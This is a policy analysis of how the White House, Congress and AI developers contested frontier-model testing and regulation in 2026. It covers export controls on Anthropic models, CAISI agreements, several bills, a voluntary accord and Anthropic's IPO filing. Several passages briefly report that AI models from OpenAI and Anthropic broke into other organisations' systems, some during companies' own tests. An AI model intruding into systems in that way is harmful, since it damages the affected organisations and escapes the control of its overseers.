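The White House can act in days, while Congress usually takes years, so the executive may have replaced the legislature as developers' main fear. Suppose a developer loses $50 million for each week that a new model is off the market. A shutdown as long as Anthropic's would cost it about $129 million. If refusing a government request raises the chance of a shutdown from 5% to 35%, agreeing is worth about $39 million, compared with only $10 million in the earlier example of a $500 million law.

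The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Google, Microsoft and xAI had not signed agreements with CAISI while California debated two bills and Europe wrote its Code of Practice. They signed within weeks of the White House changing its attitude, when Congress had still passed no testing law. This is consistent with Posner and Vermeule's point about deadlocked legislatures.

However, Mythos had also made technical help more valuable, so the May agreements don't settle whether developers acted out of fear. A company that had just seen what the new models could do to software might have wanted government experts to examine its own models. OpenAI's limited launch in June is much better evidence of fear, because keeping a finished product from paying customers brings a company very little technical help.

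The Council on Foreign Relations expected American developers to join the new framework "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later", as quoted by hightechir, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. This reasoning is close to the theory of legislative threats, except that the more invasive regulation could come from the Commerce Department just as well as from Congress.

The White House's pressure was seriously flawed as a threat because developers had little reason to believe they would be left alone if they cooperated. Halfteck's theory requires such a promise. Anthropic had been working with government testers since 2024 and still lost two models for 18 days. If the developer in the example thinks that agreeing to a request would lower the chance of a shutdown only from 35% to 25%, agreeing is worth about $13 million instead of $39 million. Clear conditions for release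 would have given developers a stronger reason to meet them.

The executive's power may also be short-lived. A court might have ruled for Legion, and one might rule for the next customer or developer that sues. A separate analysis in Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop compulsory clearance of models unless it had a plausible basis in statute. Export controls also directly restrict only foreigners, so a developer that can reliably check its users' nationality could keep selling to Americans.

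### Do developers now want a law?

Arbitrary treatment by officials can make a statute more attractive to developers. After the June order, Anthropic said that officials should be able to "block unsafe deployments as part of a statutory process" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)), and that the process should be transparent and grounded in technical facts. This goes further than the access-only testing that companies have usually tried to avoid. Ball made a milder proposal, in which federal law would require safety frameworks and government-certified private auditors would check whether companies followed them.

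A developer that wants a testing law has no reason to try to prevent one by letting testers in. Suppose the law would cost a developer $500 million but end improvised restrictions that it expects to cost $600 million over the same period. The law would leave it $100 million better off. If it expects the restrictions to cost only $200 million, the law would leave it $300 million worse off, and lowering the chance of the law by two percentage points would be worth $6 million.

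The evidence that developers' preferences changed is thin. Anthropic already thought some legislation was useful before the export controls, since it had endorsed SB 53 a year earlier. OpenAI asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases", which the White House could provide without Congress. In May, some in the industry had opposed even a voluntary review because it might turn into licensing. The events of June proved them partly right, and they could conclude that any government involvement is dangerous.

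### Does executive action let Congress off the hook?

Members of Congress may feel less need to legislate if the White House appears to be dealing with the problem. The order gave them a reason to wait at least until August, when the framework was due. The Congressional Research Service set out two options for them, keeping the voluntary approach or requiring tests before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warned that using voluntary schemes in place of law indefinitely could lead to a decade of commitments with no enforceable accountability.

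The order might halve the chance of a law whether or not companies cooperated, from 12% to 6% for a developer that refuses testing and from 10% to 5% for one that cooperates. Cooperation would then be worth $5 million instead of $10 million, and the threat of legislation would be weaker while the threat of executive action was growing.

Most of the visible evidence from the summer suggests the opposite. House members questioned Kessler about the export controls, and senators wrote to ask which legal powers the administration was using. Members of Congress also introduced or drafted several bills on frontier models. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued in May that stable policy would have to come from Congress as long as a phone call could change the president's mind. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and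 judicial review.

These proposals would restrain officials as well as developers. That might win over legislators who distrust the White House more than they distrust AI companies, but it might also lose the votes of Republicans who don't want to limit the president's power.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had still not published it on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. Without that information, legislators would struggle to judge whether the voluntary scheme made a law unnecessary.

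## June to December 2026: bills in Congress and a White House accord

Two days after President Trump signed his June order on AI, six members of the House of Representatives published a 269-page discussion draft, a proposed law that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce it as a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group. By early December, members of both chambers had proposed several more laws for frontier developers, some of them much stricter, but none of the proposals had become law. Six companies had also made new voluntary promises to the White House.

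### A bargain over state laws

Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan finally joined him, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

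Supporters of regulation would have gained much in return. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, or face fines and court orders. The draft would also have written CAISI and its evaluations into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would have made the centre harder to abolish. Without such a law, a commerce secretary had been able to rename it and change its mission by announcement.

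The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called the override of state laws a non-starter. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

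A federal bill is less threatening to developers if it preempts state laws. Suppose a federal law would cost a developer $500 million but free it from state duties that cost $150 million. Its net cost would be $350 million, so lowering its chance of passing by two percentage points would be worth $7 million to the developer. If the state laws stayed in force, the same reduction would be worth $10 million.

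On July 23 the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes duties that increased with a company's size. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the federal bill would have covered some young companies that spend heavily before they sell much.

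*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. A new under secretary of commerce would license the private auditors and receive incident reports. According to the same office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for auditors and the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Because the bill relies on private auditors, a developer could probably comply without giving CAISI a model to test.

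The July bill also gave the government an emergency authority and limited preemption to three functions. *Congress moves at tech pace* says these functions still overlapped with what SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate. Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

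### September's rush of proposals

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then lawmakers were under much more pressure to act. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and in early September several current and former employees of the two companies warned publicly that their products could threaten human existence.

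Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the incidents to press their leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

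The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer than any other federal proposal to requiring the testing that CAISI's agreements now leave voluntary. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the department would have to start the programme within 90 days, and a developer that disobeyed would pay at least $1 million a day. SB 53, by comparison, limits fines to $1 million per violation. Even so, a developer that loses $50 million for each week a model is off the market might rather pay $7 million a week in fines than wait for the testers, unless a court stopped the release or the fine was far above the minimum.

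Hawley still wanted to pass his bill although the administration was already running tests. He was glad that officials were doing some testing informally, but wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This was discouraging for a developer hoping to prevent a law by cooperating, because its cooperation had shown Hawley that government testing could work, and he now wanted to make it permanent.

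Another bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It would also require companies to report incidents and keep forensic records, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Senator John Kennedy planned another kill-switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI. Senators expected none of these bills to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

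John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Their talks involved the most powerful participants but produced the least public text. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted developers to owe the public a duty of care. Their draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

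A developer could reasonably have taken that report seriously. As majority leader, Thune decides which bills reach the Senate floor, so a draft with his support would avoid an obstacle that had stopped most others. But when reporters asked him about his own bill on September 15, he said only that "we'll see" whether it got any traction. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was outside the negotiations and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Roll Call reported that no bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

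Campaigners tried to stop senators from accepting voluntary measures as a substitute for binding federal standards. In a letter on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency but argued that it "will continue to fall short" without such standards. They wanted the government to set the standards, require independent audits and allow stricter state laws.

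### Trump and Johnson against a law

Trump dismissed the warnings on social media on September 14, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and added that China would do nothing to hinder AI. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!"

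Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, preferred to leave safety to the companies. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he told reporters the next day. He argued that the United States would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium on developing AI. He had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the November election.

Johnson's argument about China is a serious objection to a long pause but a much weaker objection to testing. Developers could keep building models under both the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. An American company might lose some sales during a two-week test, especially if the testers were short of staff, but the test could run while the company prepared its launch. The argument is stronger against a power to order companies to slow down, because Chinese companies would not have to obey.

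In June, the Trump administration took two Anthropic models off the market without a new law. That lends weight to Trump's claim about existing powers and weakens the case that the government needs a statute to stop a dangerous model. But critics disputed the order's legal basis, and officials had still not published their framework for reviewing models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking to see the terms, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework. A statute could make the rules public even if it gave the president no new power.

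The statements by Trump and Johnson made a law before the election very unlikely. Even if the Senate had passed a bill in September, Johnson would not have brought it to a vote in the House, and Trump would probably have vetoed it. A company that was worried about legislation that month must have been thinking about the next Congress.

### The accord of September 29

Johnson also told reporters on September 15 that he and Trump "are summoning" AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later, six companies agreed with the White House on commitments about audits and internal controls. Duball's report on the accord quoted a description of the commitments as "morally binding". No statute backs them, so a company cannot be fined for breaking one, though it faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

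The White House commitments of 2023 had the same weakness, but officials have since set a timetable for the new ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on December 3 a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That is four weeks, whereas the FRONTIER Act would have given officials 180 days just to write the rules for licensing auditors.

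Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will have more trouble judging the audit. An auditor hired in late December may not have tested anything by the deadline. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also avoid a demanding one, the problem licensing was meant to reduce. Companies can therefore keep the promise on paper fairly easily, and a mild threat could have been enough to make them give it.

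Some of the timing suggests that developers were responding to Congress. Reports of a bipartisan Senate bill appeared on September 10, and within four days developers knew that negotiators wanted a power to block releases. The accord followed on September 29. In it, companies voluntarily promised audits, which were also central to the FRONTIER Act, and they could hope that this would remove one of the best reasons for passing the act.

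But neither the senators nor the speaker made a complete threat in Halfteck's sense, which combines a warning with a promise. Hawley and Blumenthal warned the companies but did not offer to drop their bill. Johnson offered to leave the companies alone, but before they had promised anything. A developer listening to both could conclude that signing would not satisfy the senators and that refusing would not change the speaker's mind.

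Pressure from the White House explains the accord better than the bills in Congress do. Trump had boasted of his criminal and regulatory powers the day before Johnson announced the summons, and every developer had seen the government use export controls in June. The president could delay a product within days, so refusing him was riskier than disappointing a senator whose bill had no date for a vote. The companies may also have thought that outside audits would reassure customers after a summer of break-ins.

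Some developers may simply have wanted rules. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He thought independent monitors inside the companies were one of the most promising suggestions, but wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. A developer that agrees with him could use the accord to start early and perhaps to influence the eventual statute.

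Whatever the companies' motives, the accord could still help forestall a law, most likely by persuading undecided senators. In September Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself before Congress wrote some of the results into law. A senator who shares this view could cite the accord as a reason to wait a year and see how the audits go, then vote to make them compulsory, much as California's legislators did with companies' voluntary safety frameworks in SB 53.

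Members of Congress who already wanted a law still asked for more after the accord. The three main proposals they published in November and December would all let the government block a dangerous model. These went further than the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought could forestall stronger regulation.

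### Stricter bills after the election

Democrats won the November midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January. On November 19, two weeks after the vote, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They released its text as a discussion draft on December 2. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

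The table compares these bills with the broader proposals that came before them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Testing or audits | Power to block a model | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June 4) | Obernolte, Trahan and four others; three from each party | Third-party audits | Court orders against developers that break the rules | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, replaced by FRONTIER |
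| FRONTIER Act (July 23) | The same six members | Yearly audits by licensed private bodies | Emergency authority | Overrides them on three functions | Referred to House committees |
| Senate draft (mid-September) | Senate negotiators | Duty of care | Yes | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 19) | Trahan | Evaluation by independent bodies | Yes | Allows stronger ones | Summary published, text to follow |
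| SAFE AI Act (December 2) | Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy; two Democrats and a Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Allows stronger ones | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (December 3) | Schiff, a Democrat | Evaluation by independent bodies | Yes; approval required before release | Allows stronger ones | Introduced in the Senate |

The SAFE AI Act would change government testing the most. Evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and again before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities and require humans to keep overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

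Testing before internal use matters because a developer may run a new model on its own computers for months before selling it. Several of the summer's break-ins happened during companies' own tests, so a check just before a public launch would have come too late to prevent them.

Jacobs does not want the government to rely on voluntary cooperation. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she said the bill would ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise". Testing under CAISI's agreements would not answer that objection, because a company can end those agreements. Maloy's reason was more modest, in that she wanted developers to show they had "done their homework" before a system went into wide use, and liked having outsiders check that work.

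The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues saw this as formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. If they are right, the bill may add less of a burden on developers than it appears to. A company that already waits for officials to clear a model would still wait, but under published rules. It would also lose any chance it had of getting an exception informally.

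The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It has lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, at least for now. Trahan was still talking to him in December, but he had not formally joined the new version. He had wanted the bill to preempt state laws from the start, and the new version would leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan may have made the bill more acceptable to Democrats but lost Republican votes that it will need in the Senate.

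### The votes a bill would need in 2027

All bills in the present Congress will lapse in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic control of the House will help, because the new leaders can schedule a vote that Johnson would not. They will also choose the committee chairs.

A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House when all 435 seats are filled, and even the smallest possible Democratic majority could supply them all. Passing a bill in the Senate is much harder because ending debate takes 60 votes. Democrats need at least 51 seats to control the Senate, since the Republican vice president breaks ties, and with 51 they would still need nine Republicans to end debate. They and their independent allies held 47 seats before the election, so they would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60 on their own.

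Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. With the smallest possible majorities, Democrats would need 72 House Republicans and 16 Republican senators, about a third of the party in each chamber. The SAFE AI Act started with one Republican supporter, and Democrats would need 55 in the House even if they held 235 seats there.

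Sponsors could make a veto less attractive by attaching a testing law to a bill that the president wants, such as the annual defence act, which has carried AI provisions before. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to reject the testing law. But Republican senators could still block the testing law or demand its removal, so this approach would help most with a fairly modest law.

The president's opinion affects the Senate vote too, since Republicans are more likely to support a bill if he does. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that Trump will come to back a testing law. If he does, the developer gives the bill a 90% chance of passing the House and a 70% chance of passing the Senate. If he doesn't, it puts the chance of Congress passing a law over his veto at 1%. The chance of a law is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 13%, nearly all of it from the case where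 Trump changes his mind.

Under these assumptions, the White House accord could be worth a lot to developers even if it changed no votes in Congress directly, because satisfying the president would make a law less likely. If the companies' promises lower the chance of Trump backing a law from 20% to 10%, the chance of a law falls to about 7%. For a developer that would lose $500 million under the law, that drop is worth about $31 million, probably much more than the cost of an auditor.

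The numbers are invented. Trump's opinion could also change for reasons that companies cannot control. He went from promising not to regulate AI developers to restricting Anthropic's models in about a year. A serious attack by an AI system might change his mind again and could frighten enough Republicans to make an override possible. Solender noted that Congress passed several large bipartisan laws after the pandemic and the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol.

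The new House majority can affect testing without passing a law. Its committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes, and Hashim and colleagues expected many more hearings and subpoenas in 2027 as Congress investigates the chipmaker Nvidia. Lieu had suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. Developers should therefore expect lawmakers to learn more about what government testers have found.

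This could encourage developers to act on the findings. In the earlier example, a $20 million repair was worth only $4 million to a developer that saw a one-in-ten chance of lawmakers learning about the testers' warning. If subpoenas raise that chance to six in ten, the repair is worth $24 million and the developer should make it. This still holds only if the developer thinks angry lawmakers could get a law past the president.

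### An eighteen-month wait

Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would start only 18 months later. If Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, they would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends, so his successor would do almost all of the enforcing. If Trump kept vetoing such bills and his successor signed one on July 1, 2029, its main duties would not begin until 2031.

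The delay weakens the threat somewhat. A developer that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value a $500 million cost at about $413 million if it came in two years and about $342 million if it came in four. Lowering the chance of the law by two percentage points would then be worth roughly $8 million today with a two-year delay or $7 million with a four-year delay, instead of $10 million with none. A company that expects its main products to be obsolete by then might care much less.

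Developers could also use the time to seek a postponement. European companies won a delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules six days before many of them were due to apply. An American developer that expects to do the same might worry less about the vote in Congress and save its lobbying money for afterwards.

The wait is long for a technology that changes this quickly, and Hashim and colleagues called it the bill's biggest problem. Neil Chilson said in May that companies had released six models in three months. At that pace, they would release 36 before the main rules began. But the government would need time to prepare. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, and placing 20 evaluators in each of six companies would take 120 people, about as many as the technical staff that Britain's AI Security Institute has built up since 2023.

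The commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would start almost immediately, long before routine testing began. For the first 18 months, much of the information the secretary needed to identify dangerous models would have to come from voluntary tests. A developer could fear that letting testers in would give the secretary grounds to halt its model, and also that refusing would raise suspicion. The law would work best in that period if officials made clear that developers could keep a model on the market if they reported and fixed its problems.

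## What developers' lobbying, campaign money and investor filings show

Developers have little reason to say publicly whether they expect the MONITOR Act or something like it to become law. Saying they expect it would encourage the bill's supporters, and saying Congress will never act might provoke them. Outsiders therefore have to infer what a company believes from its actions, especially those that would waste money or risk a lawsuit if it believed otherwise.

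This evidence can mislead too. A company's lobbyists may spend most of their time on computer chips or military contracts. Its lawyers may warn investors about a law that its executives consider very unlikely. A company that drafts its own bill may fear a worse one or simply want the bill.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the form that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. An S-1 must describe the main risks to the business. If it misstates or omits something important, investors who lose money can sue without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

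This liability makes companies careful about facts, but it also encourages them to list remote risks, because investors may sue over a danger the company left out but rarely over a listed one that never happened. American courts also weigh both an event's probability and its size when deciding whether investors needed to know about it. A 40% chance of losing $1 billion and a 2% chance of losing $20 billion both have an expected loss of $400 million, so a cautious lawyer would include both, and the company doesn't have to publish either percentage.

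The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But length alone is weak evidence of unusual fear, since the quantum computer maker Quantinuum wrote 50,400 words. Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) called such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he thought some parts deserved close attention.

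We can therefore learn almost nothing from the presence of a warning about new laws, but its wording can help. Courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened, so lawyers choose carefully between writing that something "could" happen and that it "has" happened.

Anthropic mostly used "could" when it wrote about legislation. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises several of these passages. In them, Anthropic said that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could help competitors in less regulated places. It also said that future laws or executive orders could stop it from serving customers linked to China and limit how it deploys its models.

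Anthropic also told investors that it had advocated rules that could raise its costs or slow its growth relative to competitors, and that it would keep doing so, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). The company added that there was "no assurance that policymakers will adopt the approaches we support". A company might write this whether it was unsure that Congress would act or considered a law very unlikely.

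The warnings about the executive branch were more concrete, because much of the harm had already happened. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and violated the First Amendment. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

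Anthropic also described the export controls that had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June, and warned that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. The other risks it listed included a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for examining models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). That framework is formally voluntary, but Anthropic would have had less reason to warn investors about it if the company thought it could refuse to take part without consequences.

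Anthropic also told investors that officials might single it out by investigating it, enforcing rules against it that they did not enforce against similar rivals, or treating it worse in contracts and visa decisions. It attributed some of this risk to its public positions and policy advocacy, but said it expected to continue both.

Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted the first draft of its prospectus on June 1, the day before Trump signed his order on frontier models and 11 days before the export controls. It must have added its account of the controls later. By October 2, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) had reported on the prospectus's warnings about government action. The cloud analyst David Linthicum had already told Fortune (2026) "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk" in June, four days after the Commerce Department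 used its existing powers.

The filing fits the view that Anthropic feared the White House more than Congress, but its emphasis may also reflect that lawyers can describe an 18-day shutdown in detail and have little to write about a bill with no date for a vote. Anthropic's S-1 might look much the same if its executives privately expected a testing law in 2027. Government contractors also often warn about changes in regulation, as The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) observed.

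In one warning that bears directly on testing, Anthropic wrote that regulators "have and could continue to" use its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. The word "have" suggests this had already happened. The warning supports the earlier argument that cooperation can supply the evidence for a stricter law.

### The price of a delay

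Anthropic's finances also help show how much a legislative threat could achieve. Mowshowitz put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If postponing a new model cost it only 4% of weekly revenue, each week of delay would cost about $50 million.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that before approving a launch, boards should ask how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, customers and staff pay. Sharma also asked whether a safety team could still stop a release after the company missed a revenue target. The same question applies to a company's willingness to wait for government testers.

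Suppose a testing law would delay every release by two weeks, and a developer expects to release 20 models while the law is in force. If each week of delay costs $50 million, the law would cost the developer $2 billion. Voluntarily accepting the same delays to avoid the law would cost just as much. If the developer instead offered testers three days before each release, the delays would cost about $430 million. The offer would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the law by more than 21 percentage points.

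A threat of law can therefore persuade a developer to accept short tests much more easily than long ones. The most useful tests often take weeks, so even a believable threat may not secure them unless they can run while the developer prepares its launch. The calculation leaves out fines and paperwork, which would make the law more expensive and a voluntary deal more attractive.

### What lobbying and campaign spending imply

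Companies rarely spend money fighting a law they consider impossible, but their spending may show only that they see a small chance of it passing. If an industry spends $100 million to fight a law that would cost it $10 billion, the spending makes sense only if it lowers the chance of the law by at least one percentage point. The chance can't fall below zero, so the industry must have put it at 1% or more. To imply at least an even chance, the spending would have to equal at least half of what the law would cost.

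Federal lobbying disclosures show that AI developers' spending has risen rapidly. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000 in 2023, $720,000 in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but it also lobbies on social media, advertising and many other subjects.

Lobbying totals show that Washington had become more important to developers, but they are poor evidence that developers expected Congress to regulate them. Spending rose in 2025, when the Trump administration promised not to regulate the companies. It should have fallen if they had been lobbying mainly out of fear of a strict federal law. They had plenty of other things to ask for that year, including the moratorium on state AI laws.

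Campaign money is somewhat more revealing because donors choose which politicians to help or attack. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted one national framework for AI rather than separate state laws.

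Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for the US House of Representatives. By attacking him, the group could warn other state legislators that sponsoring a similar bill might damage their careers. The donors would have been wasting their money if they thought state legislatures were harmless. Meta also set up its own committees in 2025 to spend on state elections, including in California. Both choices suggest that people in the industry took state laws seriously when the White House was hostile to federal ones.

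The date of a donation matters more than the election result as evidence of what donors believed. Money committed in 2025 shows what donors feared that year, when Congress had recently refused to override state laws. They did not know that AI models would break into other organisations' systems the following summer, or that Democrats would win Congress in November 2026.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Anthropic probably thought a law was possible but not certain, since otherwise the money could change nothing. The donation doesn't show that it thought a law was likely, because even a slight chance of getting one it liked could justify the expense. At the rate of its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $20 million in less than three hours.

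The donation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wanted to prevent any federal law. A company trying only to keep Congress inactive would not pay to elect people who want Congress to act. Anthropic may have donated to gain influence over the details of a law, but that influence is worth having only if some law might pass.

Some of the most effective ways to influence a government cost almost nothing, so spending records miss them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a private dinner with Trump before a White House meeting of AI executives in September, and they reportedly discussed AI regulation, according to Lansing. David Sacks's phone call to Trump in May is another example.

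### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In the same month as its $20 million donation, Anthropic withdrew a 2023 promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up, whatever its competitors did. One reason it gave was slow government action. It said that federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that concern about safety had gained little support in Washington.

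Anthropic's explanation for changing its promise is one of the clearest signs of what a developer thought about Congress in early 2026. A company that expected a federal safety law within months could have kept its promise a little longer and let the law bind its rivals too. The explanation was also convenient for Anthropic, because the change removed the risk that it would have to stop while other companies continued. But its assessment of Washington was accurate at the time. Congress had no major frontier AI bill close to passing, and the White House opposed strict rules.

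Anthropic kept working with government testers anyway, and by early May it had renegotiated its agreement with CAISI. If it thought in February that a federal law was so unlikely, fear of one cannot explain much of its cooperation that winter. Technical help, its existing relationship with the testers and its dispute with the Defense Department are better explanations.

Under Anthropic's current policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its plan for developing or releasing a model is adequate. Sharma explained that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems pose much of the risk anyway. A law that bound every developer would weaken that argument, because stopping would no longer mean leaving the field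 to less careful rivals.

Amodei moved closer to asking for such a law in the autumn. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reported that he had argued for slowing development of the most advanced models in an essay weeks before the filing. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would unilaterally accept evaluators embedded in the company, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

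If Mowshowitz is right, the embedded evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be less of a threat to Anthropic than to a rival that wants to keep evaluators out, because Anthropic would already bear much of the burden. The bill's limits on how fast capabilities may grow could also help Anthropic if they applied equally to OpenAI, Google and every other developer.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

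On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risks. But it would let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would use licensed auditors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that the self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits, Hashim reported.

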